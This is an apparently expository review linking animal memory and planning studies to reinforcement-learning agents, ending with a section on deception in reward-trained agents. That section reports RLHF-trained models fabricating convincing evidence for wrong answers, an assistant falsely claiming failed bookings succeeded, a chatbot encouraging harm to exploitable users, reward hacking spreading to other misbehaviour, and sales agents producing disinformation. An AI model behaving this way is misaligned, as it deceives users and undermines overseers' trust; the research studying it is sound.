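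Enquist and colleagues agree that mistakes are more informative than successes, and cite a 1980 experiment by Patricia Cronin as an example. Pigeons could peck a red or a green light, and only pecking red led to food, a minute later. When the same white light was shown during the delay after either choice, the pigeons pecked red and green equally often. When a yellow light followed red and a blue light followed green, they chose red about 95 per cent of the time.

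For a third group, a peck at red produced yellow, then blue, then food, while a peck at green produced blue, then yellow, then nothing. These pigeons chose green about 90 per cent of the time. Chaining predicts this error, because blue becomes valuable by coming just before food, and pecking green turns on blue at once. A pigeon that remembered the whole sequence and used it to choose would have pecked red. At least for pigeons in this task, the error is much stronger evidence for a simple mechanism than a successful simulation of good behaviour would be. Nobody has yet found a comparable error in planning tests with ravens or jays, although Brea and colleagues have proposed an experiment that they expect would distinguish their model from the planner with a moderate number of birds.

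The pigeons' confusion about order is relevant to a 2025 argument by Lind and Anna Jon-And that animals have a "sequence bottleneck", meaning that they remember the order of events poorly. In their view, an animal can simulate a possible future only if it can represent sequences faithfully, so they concluded that animals cannot simulate futures and that associative learning best explains the studies that suggest otherwise. This argument is bolder than Morgan's canon because it gives a reason why planning should be impossible and would be wrong if animals turned out to simulate futures.

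Ivo Jacobs, Tomas Persson and Peter Gärdenfors replied the same year in *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*. They claim there is "overwhelming evidence" that mammals and birds make model-based simulations, and think the bottleneck is narrower than Lind and Jon-And suppose. Their examples come from predictive maps (representations of what is likely to follow from where an animal is now), cognitive control and active sleep.

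An animal with poor memory for sequences might still be able to simulate, which leaves a gap in Lind and Jon-And's argument. An animal that has learned separately that A leads to B and that B leads to C can work out that A leads to C without having stored the three in order. The rats in the latent learning experiments may have done something similar when they began to avoid blind alleys throughout the maze. But evidence that a brain represents likely future places does not show that the animal compares several futures before it acts, and evidence from one task may not apply to another. A jay could use such predictions to find its way around a wood and still decide where to store a peanut based on what it found at its earlier caches.

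## Memory and planning in agents trained by reward, 2001 to 2026

Brea and colleagues built the ability to form memories into their simulated jays. Researchers can use artificial agents to test how much of that ability can come from training on reward. A simple test is a T-maze, a corridor that ends at a junction with two arms. A sign at the start shows which arm holds the reward, and the agent cannot see the sign after moving on. The junction looks the same on every run, so an agent without memory can only guess and is right half the time, while an agent that remembers the sign can be right every time.

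### Carrying a cue down a corridor

In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker trained agents on this task in corridors of 5 to 70 steps. The correct arm gave a reward of 4 and the wrong arm −0.1, so guessing earned an average of 1.95 per run.

Bakker's agent was a recurrent neural network, which receives its own previous activity at each step along with its current input. It learned the values of actions from temporal-difference errors, much as the conditioning models do. When the result at the junction is better or worse than expected, the error depends partly on how the network processed the sign many steps earlier, so the learning rule has to trace the error back through every step in between. In an ordinary recurrent network, this signal tends to fade. If each step preserved 90 per cent of it, only about 0.5 per cent would remain after 50 steps.

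Long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design from 1997, avoids the fading with memory cells that carry their contents unchanged from one step to the next. Units called gates control when information enters a cell, when it affects the rest of the network and when the cell resets. The gates learn their timing from the same errors that train the rest of the network. If some trace of the sign enters a cell by chance and improves the network's choice at the junction, learning strengthens the connections responsible.

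The LSTM agents learned the task in all ten runs in corridors of up to 50 steps, and less reliably in longer ones. A simpler recurrent network and a learner with a single switchable bit of memory learned it only in shorter corridors. Random signals in the corridor hardly affected the LSTM agents. They did worse on another task, balancing a pole on a cart whose controls were sometimes reversed, where a signal indicated the reversal only during the first second. Two of ten agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely with either set of controls, after about six million steps.

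Bakker did not program the network to treat the sign as important, but he did give it substantial help. He provided cells that could hold information for long periods, and a second network that predicted where the agent's value estimates would be wrong and made it explore more there. The agent therefore learned to walk steadily down the corridor and experiment at the junction. Bakker considered this crucial, because an agent that wanders in the corridor rarely experiences the sign and the reward in a consistent sequence.

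Reward changes such an agent's network connections gradually, over many runs. Once the network is trained, the sign changes the activity of its memory cells immediately, before any reward arrives, much as a chickadee's barcode forms when the bird hides a seed. Learning from reward can therefore produce a memory that records a single event without needing a reward for that event. This does not tell us how chickadees acquired their memory, since natural selection could have shaped it as training shaped the network's.

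### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

A T-maze requires an agent to remember only one of two possibilities. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) set agents a much harder task in simulated copies of real buildings. Each agent had to reach a point given as coordinates, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. It sensed only its own position and heading relative to the start. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps. It could detect a wall only by noticing that an attempted move had not changed its position as expected.

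The agents were LSTM networks that trained for about two billion steps in 483 buildings. They reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of trials in new buildings. Their efficiency score was 62.9 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent means reaching every goal by the shortest route. A hand-written program that walked towards the goal and followed any wall it hit scored 46 per cent, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

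Unlike the patch-foraging studies, this study measured how much memory contributed to performance. Agents that could use only the current observation almost never reached the goal. Performance improved as agents were able to use more of their past steps, up to about the last 1,000, during which they travelled 89 metres on average.

Wijmans and colleagues then copied the final memory of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent scored 85 per cent for efficiency and cut out many of the first agent's detours. Only part of this improvement came from the transplanted memory. Second agents that began with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower but still did better than the original agents, partly because the researchers left out the trials in which the first agent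 had failed. The 13-point difference is good evidence that the memory contained something useful about the building. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, where a remembered list of turns would have been less useful.

To find out whether the memory contained a map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from it, covering places within 2.5 metres of the agent's route. They scored each drawing by dividing its overlap with the real plan by the total area the two covered. Scores averaged 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained networks. The drawing network had also learned what buildings usually look like, and often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed. It could do this for the untrained networks too, so the difference in scores must come from what the trained agents remembered.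 Their maps tended to leave out loops that had not helped the agent reach its goal.

Agents trained to navigate do not always form a map. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes, succeeding every time there and failing every time in new buildings. They also found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents that could see, although these agents had strictly more information than blind ones. They suspect that sight made simpler solutions possible. If so, training on reward produces a map only when the task is varied and the agent has no easier way to succeed.

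The reward was also more informative than relief from hunger. At each step the agent earned points for getting closer to the goal along the shortest walkable route, which the simulator calculated from the real floor plan. During training, the agent therefore learned immediately whether a turn had been a good one, though it did not receive this guidance during testing. A young squirrel searching for a nut gets no such feedback, and its sense of its own position is presumably less accurate than the agent's error-free sensor.

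### An explicit store of past successes

LSTM agents need a great deal of training before they can remember anything useful. An alternative is to build in a store that records experiences from the beginning. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, gave their agent a table with an entry for each action in each situation it had met. At the end of an episode, the agent updated each entry as follows:

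Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), R}

R is the return that followed action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the highest such return so far. The agent normally chose the action with the highest Q value, and in a new situation it averaged the values from the most similar earlier situations. A single success could therefore change its behaviour in the next episode.

This agent improved faster at first than standard deep RL agents on all five Atari games in the study, though some of those agents later overtook it on two games. In a three-dimensional world where it had to collect apples and avoid lemons, it needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level of performance that took a standard agent over 40 million steps. It also learned a maze with two successive junctions, where the standard agent's average reward never rose above zero. However, that maze had a coloured cue at each junction, so the agent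 did not need to remember an earlier cue, as it would have in Bakker's T-maze.

Blundell and colleagues suggest that exact memory would suit scrub jays, which do better to remember a hiding place than to search likely areas. But their table would work badly for a jay because its entries never fall. If the jay had once found a fresh worm in a tray, the entry for digging there would stay high however many rotten worms it found later, and even after it had emptied the tray. The researchers acknowledge that the rule does not suit environments in which the same action can have different results. The table also records how well an action turned out, whereas a jay has to remember what it has just hidden before it knows whether it will benefit from hiding it.

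Another built-in memory comes from recent work on language models that act as agents over many sessions. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, modelled a memory store on the scrub jay's ability to allow for decay. A stored item's usefulness U falls with its age t:

U = V × e^(−πt/τ)

V is the item's starting value, τ is how long it should stay useful, and π is its perishability, which is near 1 for passing details and near 0 for stable facts. When the item's age equals τ, a detail with a π of 0.9 keeps 41 per cent of its value and a fact with a π of 0.05 keeps 95 per cent. The store improved answers to questions about events in long narratives, but its advantage shrank with stronger language models and reversed on tasks that required combining facts. A language model assigns each item's perishability when storing it, so the system, unlike the jays, does not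 learn from good and bad outcomes how long things last.

### Planning with and without built-in search

Some of the best-known reinforcement learning agents plan because their programmers gave them a way to plan. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the rules of the game to explore possible continuations before each move. Its successor, MuZero, learns its own model of the game but searches it with the same procedure. Training on reward improves the suggestions and estimates, but the programmers built in the search. These agents clearly compare predicted futures, but they provide little evidence about whether reward can produce that ability.

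Agents with no search procedure and no separate model of their world provide a better test. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained such agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agents received a reward of 10 for finishing a puzzle and 1 for each box they put on a target. They lost 1 for moving a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

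The most successful agent was a recurrent network called DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of units for each square, and it updates this memory several times before each move. The table compares DRC with other networks on new puzzles, after a billion steps of training.

| Network | What the design provides | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | Memory laid out like the board, with repeated updates | 99% |
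| ResNet | Many layers, but no memory | 96% |
| I2A | Explicit simulation of future moves | 84% |
| LSTM | Memory without the layout of the board | 74% |
| VIN | A built-in routine for calculating values | 56% |

DRC did better than networks designed for planning, although an earlier study with somewhat different training had reported 90 per cent for I2A. A ResNet scored nearly as high as DRC without being able to carry a plan from one move to the next, so the high score does not establish that DRC plans.

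Guez and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of planning. DRC, which had trained on puzzles with four boxes, lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance on puzzles with seven. When they forced it to wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more of a set of harder puzzles. The board did not change while it waited, so the improvement must have come from the extra computation. A plain LSTM gained nothing from waiting. Extra computation helps a planner, but it could also help an agent that uses a complicated rule of thumb and needs several updates to apply it.

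### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC network. They first decided what it might look like. For each square of the board, they asked whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would push the next one. They also asked whether the agent would later move onto the square and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. They got the correct answers by watching what the agent went on to do.

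Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. The network has 32 units for each square of the board in each of its three layers. For each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never), a probe multiplies the activity of a square's 32 units in one layer by learned weights and adds up the results. It predicts the answer with the highest total. A probe this simple can do little calculation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the network. As a check, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board. These did far worse, so the original probes were not just working out the solution from the positions of the boxes.

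When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious but impossible route and replaced it with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

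But a network might contain information about its future moves without using it. To test whether the network used it, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route and changed the network's activity. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's 32 weights for "never" to the activity, and at the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after changes of similar size based on random weights.

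| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In their examples, the decoded plan changed to follow the new route. This is strong evidence that the network's representations guide its behaviour. No experiment on planning in ravens or jays has provided such evidence, because nobody can yet edit a bird's supposed plan and see whether the bird acts differently.

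### Does the agent search?

The hand-made levels were fairly easy, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used much harder ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the plan for a box altered its movement as intended in 49 per cent of cases. Changes that would have ruined the puzzle often failed, and the figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted success in any new direction that did not obviously trap the box. Changing the representation of the agent's own path worked in only 7 per cent of cases, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' levels. The methods differed, but it seems likely that on hard puzzles the plan consists mainly of where the boxes should go.

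The agent also sometimes walked in circles before making a push that it could not undo. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, so circling apparently gave it more time to think. Each step slightly reduces the reward, but an early mistake can lose the agent the 10 points for finishing. Training therefore favoured the habit, although nobody had designed the agent to pause.

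The two groups disagree about how to describe what the agent does. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them guide its actions. They think DRC meets this definition because it drops routes that will not work. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, estimating the outcome of each and choosing the best. They could not find any representation of how good competing plans were, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search.

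A later study of such a network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain both findings. It found that the network stores future moves in particular groups of units. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these moves step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections encode how each action changes position, so they form part of a learned model of the game. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route develop. The network can therefore abandon a blocked route without scoring every complete plan.

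DRC is thus a model-free learner that came to contain part of a model. "Model-free" describes how reward changed its connections during training, but when the trained network faces a new puzzle, it predicts the results of moves it has not yet made. In the disputes about animals, "it learned this from reward" and "it plans" therefore need not be competing explanations, since both are true of DRC. The chaining model of ravens cannot plan, but a brain that learns from the same rewards may be able to.

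The result is still narrow. Guez and colleagues trained the network on 900,000 puzzles and gave it a memory shaped like the board, which it could update repeatedly. This design suits a puzzle where every move affects neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a ResNet and in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

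### A theorem about general agents

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could extract the model from its policy.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the rules do not change. It also assumes that the agent follows instructions to achieve goals of up to n steps, and that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible for any agent, where δ is its permitted rate of failure. Under these conditions, the agent's choices can be used to estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The estimates become more accurate as n increases.

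The proof relies on giving the agent a choice of goals. Suppose pushing a box on a slippery floor moves it 70 per cent of the time, and an ideal agent will make ten attempts. Before it starts, it must choose between two goals, "the box moves at most k times" and "the box moves more than k times". At k = 6, the first goal has a 35 per cent chance of success, so the agent chooses the second. At k = 7, the first goal has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches to it. An observer who sees only these choices can infer that the probability of moving the box is about 70 per cent. If that probability were 20 per cent, the agent would switch at k = 2.

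Richens and colleagues also showed that the argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals, since these can choose well without knowing the probabilities. The theorem therefore links a model of the world to long-term, flexible behaviour rather than to reward maximisation. An agent that maximises a single reward in a single task may not need a complete model. The basic theorem also excludes cases where the agent can observe only part of its environment, as is normal for a squirrel looking for its nuts.

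The theorem shows that an agent "contains" the environment's rules only in the sense that its choices would carry enough information to reconstruct them. It does not show that the agent represents those rules separately or consults them before acting, which is what the Sokoban researchers were looking for. The theorem would apply to any sufficiently capable agent, whether its abilities came from learning, selection or programming.

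### Language models and the contribution of pretraining

A large language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. If it later learns from reward, it starts with a great deal of knowledge about how people reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model worked on problems whose answers a program could check. It received reward for a correct final answer and for following a set format, but not for particular steps of reasoning.

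On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training by reward. Its answers grew much longer, and it often checked or corrected its work. Bush and colleagues compare this to the way the Sokoban agent revises its plans. But the Sokoban network started with random connections, so its planning must have come from training on the task. DeepSeek's model had already been trained on text containing many examples of people checking their work, so the reward may only have made it check its own work more often.

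Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this possibility in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The invented figures below for two problems illustrate why this matters.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, at least one success in 256 attempts |
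|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model much more reliable, but it can now solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Those trained with RL did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that current RL methods mostly make a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Their test is imperfect because a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning or luck, especially when the answer is a small whole number.

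Another result from 2025 supports their conclusion. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random, and its score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when rewards were based on correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something already in the model. Other model families did not improve in this way, which suggests that the effect depended on how Qwen had been pretrained.

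There is also evidence that RL can add abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used RL to train a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. It is hard to be sure that such an ability is new, because nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, and a model with a very small chance of solving a problem can fail on every attempt.

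Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue avoided this difficulty in December 2025 by training small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. RL extended what the models could solve, even when they were allowed 128 attempts, if the training problems were slightly too hard for them. It added little on problems they had already mastered. The models could transfer their reasoning to a new kind of setting only if they had seen at least a little of that setting in pretraining. In these experiments, RL created abilities by combining and extending skills the models had first acquired by predicting text.

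## Deception in agents trained by reward, 2017 to 2026

DeepSeek's model got its reward from a program that checked its final answers. For many other agents, reward depends on the decisions of a person or another agent. If that party knows less than the agent about something relevant, misleading it can bring more reward than informing it. An agent can learn to mislead by trial and error, as long as it sometimes does so by chance and gains from it.

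A trained agent that misleads others may not have learned to do so from reward. To find out, we can check whether the behaviour was present before the reward training, whether it disappears when the reward changes, and whether it depends on what the other party knows. Only an agent that adjusts to what the other party knows could be deceiving intentionally, and even then it might just be responding to simple cues.

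### Why bluffing pays

A single bet in poker shows how reward can favour deception. Suppose the pot holds 1 unit, and only the bettor knows whether their hand is certain to win or certain to lose. The bettor can give up the pot or bet 1 unit. The opponent can then fold, which leaves the pot to the bettor, or call by matching the bet. The bettor always bets a winning hand, and so only has to decide how often to bluff by betting a losing one.

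Let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls a bluff gains 2 (the pot and the bet), and one who calls a winning hand loses 1. Folding brings 0. On average, calling therefore brings

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

This is zero when b = 1/3. Now let c be the share of bets that the opponent calls. A bluff gains 1 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls, so on average it brings

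(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

This is zero when c = 1/2. If a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half of all bets, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing policy alone. The table shows what happens when the bettor departs from it.

| Share of bets that are bluffs | Opponent's average gain from calling | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's gain from each bluff after that reply |
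|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | Always fold | 1 |
| 33.3% | 0 | Calling and folding do equally well | 0 if the opponent calls half the time |
| 50% | 0.5 | Always call | −1 |

Bluffs succeed until the bettor makes them too often. If half the hands are winners, a bettor who never bluffs earns 0.5 per hand on average, because the opponent learns to fold to every bet. A balanced bettor earns 0.75, because the opponent calls half of the bets made with winning hands and loses an extra 1 each time. If both players could see the cards, the opponent would call every bluff, and bluffing would always lose money.

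Both calculations use only the gains and losses that follow an action and how often they occur, so neither requires a concept of belief. All of this information is available to a model-free learner. The mathematician John von Neumann described bluffing as partly a matter of asking yourself what the other man will think you mean to do. People may well bluff this way, but a player could arrive at the same frequencies without considering what the opponent thinks.

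### Bluffs in Stratego

The board game Stratego offers many more opportunities to bluff. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, and then the weaker piece leaves the board. The strongest piece is the 10, but the low-ranked Spy can capture it by attacking first.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, an agent that learned Stratego entirely by playing against itself. It does not search through future moves or calculate how likely each hidden enemy piece is to have a given rank. Simple learners in such games can circle around the equilibrium, as each keeps adjusting to the other. To prevent this, the researchers modified the reward during training to draw the policy towards a reference policy,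 which they updated repeatedly. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online platform with many of the strongest human players, and reached third place in its rankings.

In one Stratego match, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified piece, as a player might with the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture it and lost the Spy, because the piece was only a Scout, ranked 2. In another match, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 in a way that the opponent apparently took for a bluff. The opponent attacked the 10 with an 8 and lost the 8.

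Since DeepNash started without human examples, it must have learned these tactics from reward. Perolat and colleagues did not retrain it with a different reward or with the pieces face up, but the poker calculation suggests bluffing would disappear if nothing were hidden.

It is harder to establish whether the bluffs depend on what the opponent knows. At each move, the network receives a summary of the ranks each piece could still have, given what both players have seen. The summary includes DeepNash's own pieces, so the programmers supplied much of the information it needs to tell which of its ranks the opponent has already discovered. DeepNash also seems to favour keeping its ranks hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move no chance, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. A direct test would present the same position twice, first with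 the Scout's rank hidden and then with it revealed, to see whether DeepNash still chased the 8 the second time. Even if it stopped, it might only have learned that hidden pieces make better bluffs. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" as a human observer naturally might.

### Feigned interest in a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls by exchanging written messages. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each side, but each side valued the items differently and could not see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

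Unlike DeepNash, these agents began as a network trained to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The researchers then trained the network by RL against a fixed copy of the imitation model, using the network's score in the final deal as the reward. Some versions also looked ahead, simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages and sending the one with the highest expected score. The table gives the average scores, counting a failed negotiation as 0.

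| Agent | Agent's score and imitation model's score | Agent's score and person's score | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Looking ahead | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL and looking ahead | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

RL alone helped against the imitation model but not against people, who were more willing to walk away from a stubborn partner. Lewis and colleagues also found many cases where an agent showed interest in a worthless item and later conceded it. In their example, only the hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it offered to take just the hats. The person agreed, and the agent got all 10 points.

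Lewis and colleagues say that their agents learned to deceive simply by trying to achieve their goals. The behaviour fits functional deception, but the evidence that reward training produced it is incomplete. They do not report how often the imitation model did the same. They describe the people in the data as generally honest, so some may not have been. Their example also comes from an agent that looked ahead by simulating the conversation, so the tactic might have come from the simulation rather than from what the network had learned through reinforcement learning.

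The study gives no reason to think that the agents tracked what their partners knew, because the values were hidden in every negotiation. An agent that had only learned to open with a large demand would often appear to want items that were worthless to it. An experimenter could test whether agents track their partners' knowledge by revealing an agent's values to its partner and telling the agent so. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used the same game with current language models and applied RL to make dialogue less deceptive.

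### Answers that convince human judges

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. This rewards answers that seem right to people, even when they are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing.

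In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each response. The researchers tried two rewards for this task, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The second task was programming, in which ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct. During training, however, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the checks that students had made in a pilot study.

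| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong responses that evaluators accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

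After training, people approved of the models' answers more, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not simply become careless.

The models fabricated evidence for wrong answers even before RLHF, but evaluators sometimes found it nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the fabricated evidence was more persuasive and the arguments more consistent. Reward training therefore refined a behaviour the models already had.

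Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with rewards for truly correct answers and programs. Correctness rose, and wrong responses misled people much less than under the original rewards. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of reward mattered, because the researchers changed it and compared the results. They did not test whether the new reward could correct a model that had already become misleading.

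The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could not have adjusted to what each one knew. They seem to have learned what persuades hurried readers in general. A model that argued convincingly for a wrong answer also may not have been able to identify the right one. The results therefore show functional deception at most. The time limits may also have made the effect larger.

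### Bookings that failed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a case in which the user could not see an important fact. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

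In one setting, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give negative ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. Before training, the model's behaviour in these settings was almost entirely proper, though there were a few exceptions elsewhere, such as some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

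These results are stronger evidence than the negotiation study that reward training produced the deception, because they compare the same model before and after training. The model could presumably already lie after pretraining on human text, but reward made it lie in a situation where it had previously told the truth.

When the researchers changed the reward by using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the assistant no longer learned to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned another misleading tactic, steering users away from booking, because users still disliked hearing about errors.

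In another experiment, a chatbot was trained on simulated conversations about personal problems. Two per cent of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement almost only to the 2 per cent, whom it could recognise from descriptions of their character. This is strong evidence that its behaviour followed the reward.

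But recognising who will reward a reply differs from tracking what that person knows. In the booking task, no user could see the error, so the researchers could not tell whether the assistant was responding to users' ignorance. They could have tested this by showing the error message to some users and telling the assistant which ones. In the conversations about personal problems, the model's written reasoning sometimes expressed willingness to manipulate users, usually supposedly for their own good. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies.

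The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Real people might notice a missing booking and complain, though perhaps only after giving a good rating. Wen and colleagues used real judges and found a milder effect in the same direction, which makes the general result more credible.

### From one kind of cheating to others

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designer intended the reward to measure. It does not always involve deception. In a 2016 case, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points, and anyone watching could see that it was not racing properly.

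In language models, training on one kind of cheating may also encourage others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this research, argues that reward hacking in these models is no longer just a collection of local bugs, partly because the models can reason about how people evaluate them. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with flattery, to see whether they would go on to tamper with their own reward. Williams and colleagues point out that the models did so only very rarely. In their own experiments, harmful behaviour consistently carried over to related settings and often to quite different ones.

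In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave outside the situations where cheating had earned them reward.

This spread matters for the claim that reward explains deception. If a model is rewarded for cheating in one task and later misleads someone in another, no reward has strengthened the second act. The model must have generalised, much as scrub jays that had stolen food began to move their own without ever being rewarded for doing so. How far a model generalises presumably depends on the associations it formed in pretraining, where texts about one kind of dishonesty often describe others. Reward would then be part of the cause, but someone who knew only the reward could not predict the behaviour. Removing the original reward afterwards also might not remove everything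 that had developed from it.

### Agents with something to sell

Commercial uses give agents similar incentives. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. These increases occurred despite explicit instructions to the models to remain truthful.

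The last figure must be a relative increase, so the model was already producing some disinformation before it was optimised. If it was producing little, the absolute change could be small. In other tasks the starting level is clearly high. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied language-model agents that bid against one another and found a deception rate above 84 per cent before the agents began improving their strategies through experience. Explicit permission to deceive led them to include more fabrication in their bids but did not help them win. Later competition could not have introduced the deception, but the result does not show whether it came from pretraining or from earlier rewards, because the agents had already gone through their developers' training.

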